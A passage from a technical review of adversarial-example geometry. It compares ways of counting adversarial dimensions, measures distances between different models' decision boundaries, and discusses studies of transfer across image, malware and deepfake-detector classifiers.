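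The formula for two flat boundaries predicts such a reduction, at least for an $L_2$ budget. If two linear classifiers have unit gradients at an angle $\theta$, the gradient of their average output has length $\cos(\theta/2)$. When both boundaries are at distance $d$, the average classifier's boundary is at distance $d/\cos(\theta/2)$, so its count of orthogonal adversarial perturbations equals the number that the two classifiers can share. Kariyappa and Qureshi interpret their result as a smaller overlap between the networks' adversarial regions, but part of it could come from gradient masking, which produced the zeros on ImageNet.

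## What the dimension of an adversarial region means

In the strict mathematical sense, an adversarial region has as many dimensions as the input space. A perturbation that moves an image across the decision boundary still does so after a small enough change to any of its values, and on MNIST there are 784 of them, one per pixel. Researchers who report that an adversarial region has 25 dimensions, or 3,060, are measuring something else, and they use "dimension" for at least four different quantities. The table gives each quantity for a linear classifier on 784 pixels, with inputs at a distance of 1 from the boundary and an $L_2$ budget of 5.

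| Quantity | What it measures | Value for this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal count | How many mutually orthogonal perturbations of one input fool the model | 25 |
| Universal directions | How few directions can be combined to attack most inputs in a dataset | 1 |
| Random-subspace size | How many dimensions a randomly chosen subspace needs before it contains an attack on a typical input | about 31 |
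| Class-region dimension | In how many directions the inputs that the model assigns to one class vary | about 784 |

All four numbers describe the same flat boundary, so two published figures can differ widely without contradicting each other. None of the four involves a second model, so orthogonal perturbations and universal directions are evidence about transfer only after someone tests them on another model. The random-subspace size is a baseline for these tests, and the class-region dimension has the weakest connection to transfer.

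### Orthogonal directions around one image

GAAS builds perturbations that all make the same angle with the gradient, while Paiton and colleagues use a greedy search. For each image, an optimiser looks for the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. It then looks for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then to the first two, and so on. The search doesn't limit the length of the perturbations, so it also shows how the distance to the boundary grows from one direction to the next.

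On CIFAR-10, the search found 50 directions for each of 100 test images. Paiton and colleagues stopped it there, so 50 is a lower bound. On MNIST, it found fewer than 30 for over 95% of 500 images, probably because most pixels in a digit image are already at or near the limits of the valid range.

The next table shows how many of the 100 CIFAR-10 images a step of a given $L_2$ length can push across the boundary. It compares an ordinary network with one of the same design whose training data included adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, which we can convert to counts because both networks originally classified all 100 images correctly.

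| Length of step | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

At a length of 0.25, a step along the tenth direction fools the ordinary network almost as often as a step along the first. A single flat boundary can't explain this, because a greedy search would succeed only once on it. If the optimiser's first direction was slightly off, later directions could also succeed, but by the argument behind Lemma 1, ten orthogonal steps of length 0.25 can all reach a flat boundary only if it lies within $0.25/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.08, of the image. For 54 of the images, the search found no boundary point within 0.1. At least 43 of these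 54 are among the 89 images for which the tenth direction reaches a boundary at 0.25. Unless the optimiser missed much closer boundary points, these 43 images have boundaries on several sides.

Some of those boundaries probably belong to different classes, since a CIFAR-10 image can border up to nine other classes. Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundaries' curvature and found that they bend both towards and away from the image. Their result is therefore more informative than the GAAS counts, which a single flat boundary could produce.

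Paiton and colleagues mixed these directions at random, with positive and negative weights equally often, which avoids the uncertainty about signs in Tramèr and colleagues' random samples. The distance to the boundary grew slowly in these mixtures, but they included only boundary points at which every pixel was still valid. For the ordinary network, that left as few as 40% of the mixtures. The slow growth therefore applies only to directions in which a valid image lies on the boundary, and many other directions may have no such image.

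Growth was also much faster on MNIST, where a step of length 2 fooled the ordinary network on about 98% of images along the first direction but only about 5% along the tenth. The finding that boundaries stay almost equally close in many directions therefore holds much better for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST.

Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images in all of these directions. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 0.5 along the first direction fooled the adversarially trained network on 28 of 100 images and the ordinary network on all 100. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter on CIFAR-10. Within the subspaces the search found, the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The perturbations became visible to a person at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network and only after the fiftieth for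 the ordinary one.

Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distance and curvature more than the network's design did, and that five MNIST networks with different random starting weights gave similar results. They didn't test whether these networks share adversarial directions, which would require trying one network's perturbations on another. Similar distances aren't enough to show it, since classifiers A and B have identical margins at (1, 1) but the shortest attack on each doesn't fool the other.

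### What clipping does to the earlier count

Paiton and colleagues object to the way Tramèr and colleagues counted because clipping pixels to the valid range changes each perturbation's direction. Across 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found no pair of perturbations that was still exactly orthogonal after clipping.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect is large. Most of an MNIST image is black, and clipping cancels any change that would darken a black pixel. If the whole image were black and the perturbations resembled random noise, clipping would cut their length from 5 to about 3.5. It would also reduce the angle between any two of them from 90° to about 71°, because all the surviving changes brighten pixels. Real digits also contain grey and white pixels, so the true angle is probably somewhat larger.

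Lemma 1 no longer limits the number of perturbations at such angles, because perturbations can share a component that points along the gradient. After clipping, 25 perturbations could all cross a flat boundary at a distance of about 2, twice the limit for orthogonal ones. The MNIST figure of about 25 shared dimensions is therefore not a count of orthogonal attacks, and the target's boundary could be farther away than such a count would imply.

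The evidence of transfer is less affected, because both networks received the same clipped images, and more than half of those that fooled the source also fooled the target, whatever the angles between the perturbations. However, all the perturbations brighten the background, so if a grey background alone confused both networks, the 25 successes would largely be one attack counted 25 times. This seems unlikely, since random noise had little effect on MNIST classifiers in experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Charles and colleagues, but attacking with a uniformly grey background would test it more directly.

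The objection doesn't affect the malware result at all, because the DREBIN perturbations switch separate groups of features and need no clipping.

### Directions that serve a whole dataset

By 2017 researchers had found that a single small pattern, called a universal adversarial perturbation, could make a network misclassify most natural images when added to them. "Universal" refers to inputs, so a perturbation can be universal for one network and harmless to every other. The class-mean shift and the max-margin direction are similar to universal perturbations because each applies the same direction to every input of a class.

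A linear classifier needs only one universal direction, its normal, which attackers follow one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. A nonlinear classifier's gradient changes from input to input, so the question is how much the gradients have in common. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, give a simple answer for classifiers with two classes. Take the gradient's direction at each input as a vector of length 1. Then choose the $k$ orthogonal axes that capture as much of these vectors' squared length as possible on average, and call the captured share $s_k$. The share of inputs for which the axes capture a length of less than $\alpha$ is at most

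$$\frac{1 - s_k}{1 - \alpha^2}.$$

If a share $p$ of the inputs falls short of $\alpha$, those inputs contribute at most $p\alpha^2$ to the average and the rest contribute at most $1 - p$. So $s_k \le 1 - p(1 - \alpha^2)$, which rearranges to the bound. For example, if ten axes capture 80% of the squared length, at least 73% of the inputs have half or more of their gradient's length within those ten dimensions. An attacker could then reach many decision boundaries by moving only within those dimensions.

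Using several universal directions lets the attacker adapt to each image. In *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024) note that attacks tailored to one image are strong but tend not to transfer, while universal perturbations succeed less often. Their method learns a set of universal directions from a dataset and attacks each image with its own weighted sum of them. They report strong attacks and good transfer on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

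Liu and Canu (2025) extend this approach in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*. They add directions with a greedy algorithm and pass each weighted sum through a nonlinear projection. They found that the space learned on one network also worked for others, and that the space learned on an ordinary network was a subset of the one learned on a robust network. They concluded that adversarial examples come from the distribution of the data.

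The implications of this for transfer depend on how the attacker chooses the weights. If the attacker computes both the directions and the weights on the source model, success on the target is ordinary transfer. If the attacker recomputes the weights on the target, success shows only that the learned space contains some perturbation that fools the target. This could still help the attacker by leaving far fewer directions to search.

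Their conclusion about the data is plausible, because the class-mean shift comes from the data alone and fools several kinds of model. But networks trained on the same images usually have similar designs, so an adversarial subspace shared by several of them could also reflect that similarity. Testing models of very different types would help separate the two explanations.

The evidence on whether universal perturbations transfer is mixed. Dohmatob and colleagues say they often transfer better than ordinary attacks, while Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, point out that they often transfer poorly between networks of different designs. Both can be true, since ordinary attacks may transfer even worse. The most striking evidence of transfer comes from *X-Transfer Attacks*, in which Huang, Erfani and colleagues made a single perturbation that fools various versions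 of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, on different tasks and kinds of image.

### Attacks inside a random subspace

Sometimes an attacker can change only part of the input, such as the readings of a few sensors. Researchers test how much this restriction protects a model by searching for attacks within a randomly chosen subspace.

For a linear classifier the answer follows from the geometry. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional space captures about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the length of any fixed unit vector, including the normal. The best perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ inside the subspace therefore moves the input about $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}$ towards the boundary. It reaches a boundary at distance $d$ if

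$$k \ge n\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

With 784 pixels, a distance of 1 and a budget of 5, this gives the 31 dimensions in the table at the start of the section. The orthogonal count for a flat boundary is $(\varepsilon/d)^2$, so the count times the random subspace dimension equals $n$. An input with more orthogonal perturbations therefore needs a smaller random subspace, and for a linear classifier both numbers measure only the ratio of the budget to the margin.

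Dohmatob and colleagues make the estimate precise. The captured length is at least $\sqrt{k/n} - t$ with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-t^2 n/2}$. For $n$ = 10,000 and $k$ = 100, it is about 0.1, and the chance that it falls below 0.05 is less than 1 in 100,000. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the boundary passes through the origin, a typical input has length 100. A perturbation a tenth of that length, inside a random 100-dimensional subspace, can move an input about 1 unit towards the boundary, which is enough to change the classifier's answer on about 68% of inputs.

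For nonlinear classifiers with smoothly changing gradients, they prove that the average share of inputs that an attacker can push across the boundary is at least

$$P\!\left(m \le \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\varepsilon\right) - \delta - \gamma.$$

Here $m$ is the model's output divided by the length of its gradient, which for a linear classifier is the margin. The subspace captures at least $\alpha$ of the gradient's direction except with probability $\delta$, and the gradient is longer than $\beta$ except on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs. The guaranteed reach is half that of the linear case. The budget must stay below $\alpha\beta/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes. Without this limit on the budget, the result would fail for a model that assigns one class only to a ball, because most lower-dimensional subspaces through a distant input miss the ball.

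Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the trade-off on trained networks. They ran projected gradient attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, confining the perturbation of each image to a new random subspace. Success depended almost entirely on one combination of budget and subspace size:

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/q},$$

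where $q$ is 2 for an $L_2$ budget and 1 for an $L_\infty$ budget. An attacker who can change only a quarter of the pixels needs twice the $L_2$ budget or four times the $L_\infty$ budget for the same success. A linear classifier explains both exponents. Under $L_2$ the captured length of the normal shrinks with the square root of $k/n$, and under $L_\infty$ each pixel adds its own contribution, so a quarter of the pixels has about a quarter of the effect.

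Godfrey and colleagues also report that success drops sharply only when the attacker controls less than about 10% of the dimensions. Their formula suggests that this threshold would be higher with a smaller perturbation budget. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack on ImageNet that changes as few as 1,665 random values out of about 150,000, or about 1%, and succeeds over 98.6% of the time. That attack queries the target repeatedly, so it doesn't rely on transfer.

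The close fit supports the view that networks behave roughly linearly near their inputs, at least for predicting how often attacks succeed. It is harder to reconcile with Paiton and colleagues' finding of boundaries on several sides. But Godfrey and colleagues average over many images and random subspaces, and an average can follow a linear rule even when the boundary around each image is more complicated.

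Random subspaces also provide a baseline for claims about shared directions. For two linear classifiers whose decision boundaries have perpendicular normals and both lie at distance 1 from an input of 784 pixels, the smallest perturbation that crosses both boundaries has length 1.41. In a random subspace of dimension $k$, it has to be longer by a factor of about $\sqrt{784/k}$, so about 63 random dimensions are enough to contain one of length 5. A learned subspace that contains attacks on two networks is therefore evidence of a common structure only if it does much better than a random subspace of the same dimension.

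### The region a model assigns to a class

The largest figures come from Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They consider every possible image that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how the samples vary, mainly with a statistic called the participation ratio:

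$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal axes. If all $n$ variances are equal, the participation ratio is $n$, and if one is much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network and about 10 for real images of a single class. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for real images.

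Salvatore and colleagues argue that this gap causes adversarial examples, because if a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to it. As evidence, they show that among 18 CIFAR-10 models, the more robust ones have lower ratios, with a ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise, but in a few classes of the most robust networks, where the ratio was lowest, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

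The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, not how many dimensions the region has. For any network whose confidence changes continuously, including a robust one with a low ratio, the region has all 3,072 dimensions if it contains at least one image. For example, if 99 directions have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 100, the ratio is only about 3.9 even though the samples vary in 100 directions. Likewise, the ratio of 10 for real images means that a few directions account for most of their variation.

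The sampling method also raises the participation ratio for fragile networks. Uniform noise already has a ratio close to 3,072, because every pixel varies independently and by the same amount. Salvatore and colleagues found that ordinary networks confidently assign noise to a class after very little change, so the samples are still almost the original noise. Samples for robust networks change much more, and their ratio falls. A high ratio therefore largely reflects a short distance from the noise to the region. The ratio for CLIP fits this reading, since it was about as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

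Their theoretical argument models the region as an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, centred at a random point. The average squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then about

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of few dimensions to about 50 for one that has them all. The distance itself therefore falls from about 22 to about 7, which is still many times larger than the 0.25 that fooled Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network on 98 of 100 images. A high dimension brings the region closer in this model, but not nearly close enough to explain adversarial perturbations.

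The correlation with robustness holds for distances from real images as well as from noise. But robustness could be lowering the ratio, rather than the reverse. Adversarial training pushes boundaries away from the training images, so noise may then have to change more, and more systematically, before the network accepts it. The experiments don't show that lowering the ratio in some other way would make a network robust.

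We also can't infer much about a second model from a high class-region dimension. Tramèr and colleagues suggested that adversarial subspaces with more dimensions are more likely to intersect. But two random subspaces almost never share a direction unless their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional MNIST space fall far short of that, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain why so many of the GAAS perturbations transferred. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 dimensions, two 3,060-dimensional subspaces would have to overlap, but class regions are not subspaces. If one model assigns "cat" to every image whose first pixel is brighter than 0.5 and another assigns it to every image whose first pixel is darker than 0.5, both regions have all 3,072 dimensions but share no images.

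## Measuring the distance between two models' boundaries

Whether a perturbation transfers depends on where the target model's boundary lies along the perturbation's path. Tramèr and colleagues measured this by following a straight line from each input, finding where each model's answer first changes, and comparing the two points.

### Two distances along one line

Let $x$ be an input and $d$ a direction of length 1. A model's minimum distance is how far the input must move in that direction before the model's answer changes:

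$$\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f, x) = \min\{\,t > 0 : f(x + t\,d) \ne f(x)\,\}.$$

"Minimum" applies only to the chosen direction, and the boundary may be much closer in another. The inter-boundary distance between two models is the absolute difference between their minimum distances:

$$\bigl|\,\mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_1, x) - \mathrm{MinDist}_d(f_2, x)\,\bigr|.$$

Suppose an attack on the source model gives a direction for each of three inputs, and the model's prediction changes at a distance of 1.6 along each direction.

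| Input | Target's minimum distance | Inter-boundary distance | A step of 1.8 fools | A step of 5 fools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.4 | both | both |
| Second | 2.0 | 0.4 | source only | both |
| Third | 5.6 | 4.0 | source only | source only |

The first two inputs have the same inter-boundary distance, but the order of the boundaries differs. At the first input, the step reaches the target's boundary before the source's, so any step that fools the source also fools the target. At the second, the step must go 0.4 past the source's boundary to fool the target. Because the inter-boundary distance is an absolute value, it doesn't show which boundary comes first. Using this distance alone, a step longer than the source's minimum distance plus the inter-boundary distance is enough to ensure transfer, though a shorter step may also transfer. Even this assumes that neither model returns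 to the correct answer further along the line, which a nonlinear model can do.

The third input shows that averages can hide failures to transfer. Over the three inputs, the mean minimum distance on the source and the mean inter-boundary distance are both 1.6. A step of 5 exceeds their sum of 3.2 but still fails to transfer at one of the three inputs. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) avoids this problem by analysing individual adversarial examples instead of overall boundary similarity.

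### Three directions, three kinds of model

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distances in three kinds of direction:

- The legitimate direction leads to the nearest test input with a different label.
- The adversarial direction leads to an adversarial example computed on the source model.
- The random direction leads to an input drawn uniformly at random, provided that the source assigns it to a different class from the starting input.

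*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* compares logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, each trained on MNIST and on DREBIN, an Android malware dataset, and pairs every source with every type of target. To find the adversarial direction, it uses the fast gradient method with an $L_2$ budget of 5 for logistic regression and the neural network, and an attack from Papernot and colleagues for the support vector machine. It then searches for each boundary along that direction in steps of 0.05, so the measured inter-boundary distance is off by less than 0.05 unless a step jumps over a very thin region. The paper allows DREBIN features to take fractional values because whole values would have made the search too coarse. The malware distances therefore describe the models' boundaries, but the paths pass through feature values that no real app can have.

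For most pairs of models and most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the source's boundary. With logistic regression as the source, for example, its boundary was about 4 from the input in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary. The pattern also held on DREBIN and with distances measured in the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Boundaries were closest in adversarial directions and farthest in random ones, which fits the earlier finding that random noise rarely fools a classifier.

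Two models' boundaries can easily be closer to each other than to the input, even if they are unrelated. In the legitimate direction, two models that label both ends of the line correctly must each have a boundary somewhere between those ends. If each boundary fell at an independent random point on the line, the average distance from the input would be half the line's length and the average distance between the boundaries would be a third of it, giving a ratio of about two thirds. The logistic regression result is stronger, with a ratio below a quarter.

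The random directions are also less varied than their name suggests. From an entirely black image, every direction towards uniform noise is only about 30° from the direction that brightens all pixels equally. Most of an MNIST image is black, so this measurement largely compares how models respond as a digit fades into grey noise. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that boundaries are close in "arbitrary" directions is broader than this measurement supports.

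In one clear exception, inter-boundary distances in the adversarial direction were much larger when the support vector machine was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this is because their implementation trains a separate classifier to tell each class from all the others, which changes the problem the attack has to solve. The support vector machine's boundary is the same whether it is the source or the target, and only the direction of measurement changes. That direction can greatly affect the distance. For example, if two linear classifiers both have a margin of 1 and their normals are 80° apart, the inter-boundary distance is 4.76 along either normal and zero along the direction halfway between them.

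### The adversarially trained target

Tramèr and colleagues then used an ordinary neural network as the source and an adversarially trained one as the target. In the adversarial direction, the mean inter-boundary distance was 0.63, up from 0.32 for an ordinary target. The mean minimum distance to the source's boundary was 1.64. The sum, 2.27, is well below the perturbation budget of 5. They concluded that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary and mostly damages the gradient that a white-box attacker relies on.

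The sum supports this only for a typical input and a generous budget. An attacker with a budget of 2 could still cross the source's boundary at the average distance of 1.64 but would fall short of 2.27. The averages also don't show how much the distances vary across inputs. They show that the target's mean minimum distance is at most 2.27. Since distances can't be negative, the target's boundary must therefore lie within 5 for at least 54% of inputs. The actual share is probably much higher, but the averages don't guarantee more. They also don't show whether adversarial training moved the boundary outwards, because the target's mean minimum distance could be anywhere from 1.01 to 2.27.

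The result also concerns an early form of adversarial training, which usually added one-step adversarial examples to the training data. This can mask the gradient, as it did on ImageNet. Later methods train on multi-step attacks, which are harder to defeat by gradient masking, and adversarial training clearly moved the boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured. If the target's boundary is farther from an input than the perturbation budget in every direction, no attack on that input transfers, however similar the boundary's shape is to the source's.

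### Class regions on a plane

A line from an input passes through very little of the space around it. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compare whole regions instead. They take the plane through three CIFAR-10 training images and record each network's label at 2,500 points on it. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks label the same, averaged over 500 such planes.

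They use real images because planes through random noise reveal little. On such planes one network, DenseNet, labelled everything "bird". They support this observation with a theorem about networks whose output lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $L/\sqrt{n}$ per unit of distance, where $n$ is the number of input values. For an image of random pixels, the output is within $t$ of its median value with probability at least

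$$1 - \frac{L}{\pi t \sqrt{n}}\; e^{-\pi n t^2 / L^2}.$$

(Their main text has $2\pi$ in the exponent, but the inequality behind the proof gives $\pi$.) With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and $L = 10$, the output is within 0.2 of the median for over 99% of random images. Fragile networks are much steeper than this. If a perturbation of length 0.25 takes a network from near certainty to below 50%, $L$ must be about 110 or more, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the uniform planes found experimentally in ordinary networks.

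Convolutional networks had similar class regions even when their designs differed. The regions of vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed from those of convolutional networks and from one another. The next table compares networks of the same design trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent from different random starting weights.

| Network | Agreement between training runs | Test accuracy |
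|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.74% | 95.30% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the agreement, since the MLP-Mixer is more accurate than the vision transformer but has lower agreement. The training method also affects agreement. An optimiser that favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss raised ResNet-18's agreement to 87.22%.

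Wider convolutional networks generally agreed more, but agreement didn't rise steadily with width. Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 with different widths, some of them on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. Very narrow and very wide networks were consistent from run to run. Networks just wide enough to fit the training data split the plane into many small regions, which changed with the starting weights.

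These planes are poorly suited to predicting transfer. If two images are 15 apart, neighbouring grid points are more than 0.3 apart, so the grid can miss a perturbation of length 0.25, which is often enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Two linear classifiers can also agree at every point of a plane through three images and still have very different normals. The parts of the normals perpendicular to the plane don't affect any label on it, but an attacker can use them.

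Both measures have been applied to distillation, which trains a student network to copy a teacher's outputs. Somepalli and colleagues found that, in nearly every case, distilled students agreed with their teachers more than ordinarily trained networks did. In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), perturbations computed on a distilled student transferred well with one-step attacks but less well with multi-step ones. The proposed explanation is that multi-step attacks move farther from the image, where the student had not learned the other model's boundaries. This is doubtful if both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, because a one-step attack already reaches it. Multi-step attacks may instead transfer less well because they fit the student's own boundary too closely.

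### A similarity score built from transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measure similarity by transfer itself. They take the images that models A and B both classify correctly, attack each model, and try the results on the other. Their score, called SAT, is the natural logarithm of the average error rate:

$$\mathrm{SAT}(A, B) = \ln\!\left(100 \cdot \frac{e_{A \to B} + e_{B \to A}}{2}\right),$$

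where $e_{A \to B}$ is the share of images on which B is wrong after an attack computed on A. (A small positive number replaces the average if no attack transfers.) The highest possible score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. If A's perturbations fool B on 40% of the images and B's fool A on 20%, the score is $\ln 30$, or 3.4. Rates of 60% and zero would give the same score, so SAT hides the direction of transfer much as the absolute value hides the order of two boundaries.

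They applied SAT to 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, a narrow range that limits the influence of accuracy on the results. For each model, they attacked 5,000 images using 50 steps of projected gradient descent and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The average score between different architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. They also compared models that shared an architecture, either ResNet-50 or a small vision transformer, and differed only in training.

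| What differed between the models | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The percentages are the scores converted back to error rates. A new random initialization changes a model's weaknesses far less than a new architecture does. Among architectural choices, the basic type of network (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer) mattered most. The first layer's design mattered about as much as the activation function or the use of attention.

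Hwang and colleagues argue that their score is more practical than the alternatives. They report that the search for Tramèr and colleagues' distances often failed to converge on ImageNet models. They add that the distances are misleading when two models disagree about the original input, because each distance then measures a change from a different answer.

Their main objection to plane sampling is weak. They point out that 500 planes can cover all 120 combinations of three CIFAR-10 classes, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes have about 166 million. A random sample doesn't need to include every combination, because its precision depends on its size and on how much the planes vary. Their measurements of precision are more useful. They compared one convolutional network with one transformer on ten separate samples. With 100 planes per sample, the plane score had a standard deviation of 1.54 percentage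 points, compared with 0.77 for the transfer rate from 5,000 images, which took about the same amount of computation. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it roughly did in their tests, 500 planes would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7. Plane sampling at the size that Somepalli and colleagues used would therefore be about as precise as SAT, but would take about five times as much computation.

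### Can the score explain transfer?

A high SAT score can't explain why attacks transfer between two models, because the score measures how well they transfer. Explaining transfer requires a measure of similarity that doesn't involve attacks. The score may still be useful for predicting other things. Hwang and colleagues found that pairs of models with lower scores reduced errors more when combined, with a correlation of −0.32 over 2,346 pairs. This is evidence that SAT measures a real difference between models, although the correlation accounts for only about 10% of the variation in error reduction.

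Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which compares outputs, from representational similarity, which compares internal activations. They note that models with similar outputs can have very different activations. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a representational score, centered kernel alignment, to study transfer between convolutional networks. Complex networks such as DenseNet had lower similarity scores, yet complex networks were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. If more similar networks were simply easier targets, we would expect the opposite.

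SAT also depends on how vulnerable the models are, as well as how similar they are. If the attack fools a robust model on only 40% of images, two identical copies of that model score $\ln 40$, or 3.7, which is lower than the score for two separately trained ordinary ResNet-50s. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training can break the score's assumptions. Five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had an average score of 3.15, which may be low partly because they resist attack.

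The perturbation budget can reverse a comparison of how similar two groups of models are. *FlyHack* (2026) measures transfer among 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system and six convolutional networks. When the perturbation size depended on the source model, attacks transferred 15% of the time between fly models and 29% of the time between convolutional networks of the same size. When the perturbation size was the same for all source models, the rates were 61% and 50%, so the fly models seemed more alike. The rates for convolutional networks come from only six ordered pairs, too few to establish which group is more similar.

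### What deepfake detectors have in common

The choice of attack matters too. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested which features shared by two models are associated with more transfer. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for every combination of six backbones (the main network designs), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training datasets. Four of the datasets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

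They then used each detector as a source, perturbing 2,000 fake images within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 to make it classify them as real. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The other was CW–EOT, which optimizes a perturbation to fool the source by a set margin and to keep working after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. Both attacks fooled the source detector almost every time.

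Detectors that share a backbone may differ in other ways, so Mamede and colleagues matched pairs of detectors before comparing them. To isolate the effect of the backbone, for example, they held the pretraining and training data of both source and target fixed, then compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. The table gives the resulting increases in attack success, in percentage points.

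| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Architecture family, but not backbone | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Sharing a backbone raises transfer far more than sharing training data under AutoAttack, but the training data matters more under CW–EOT. A similarity score based on one attack could therefore rank pairs of detectors differently from a score based on the other.

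This seems to conflict with Hwang and colleagues' finding that SAT scores from projected gradient descent and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. But they compared eight models with different architectures, all trained on ImageNet, so their test couldn't show whether an attack is especially sensitive to shared training data. They also didn't test CW–EOT.

Mamede and colleagues suggest that sharing a backbone gives detectors similar boundaries near an image, and that training on the same data makes them rely on the same fragile cues. They didn't measure gradients or internal activations, so this remains a conjecture. They also trained each combination only once, so it's unclear how much the results would change with different random starting weights.

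The average success rate over all pairs of different detectors was only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW–EOT. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many images had at least one perturbation that fooled the target, excluding perturbations from sources that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. With both attacks available, the average target still failed on 64.48% of the fakes it had originally caught. A target that resists most individual sources can therefore still be vulnerable to perturbations from the others, although an attacker would need feedback from the target to know which perturbation to use on each image.

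## Whether similar boundaries explain transfer

The usual explanation of transfer is that models trained on the same task learn decision boundaries that lie close together, so an attack that pushes an input well past the source's boundary also pushes it past the target's. Tramèr and colleagues supported this argument with their distance measurements.

### Testing the three steps

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Wu, Zhu and colleagues give the common reason for expecting close boundaries, which is that accurate models all approximate the true boundary between the classes and so should resemble each other. But accuracy constrains a model only where there are data. For example, classifiers A and B are both right about every input in their two clusters, yet their boundaries are perpendicular. We therefore have to measure whether real models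 have close boundaries. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that the boundaries of several large image classifiers align very well on a plane through a photograph, although a plane contains only two of the thousands of independent directions an attacker can use.

Attacks differ in how far they go past the source's boundary. Katzir and Elovici, in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, used one that barely crosses it. They trained a source network on MNIST and 100 target networks with the same design and training data, so only the random starting weights differed. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images with a version of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the source's boundary to find the point nearest the original image. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets, compared with 36% in a similar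 test on CIFAR-10.

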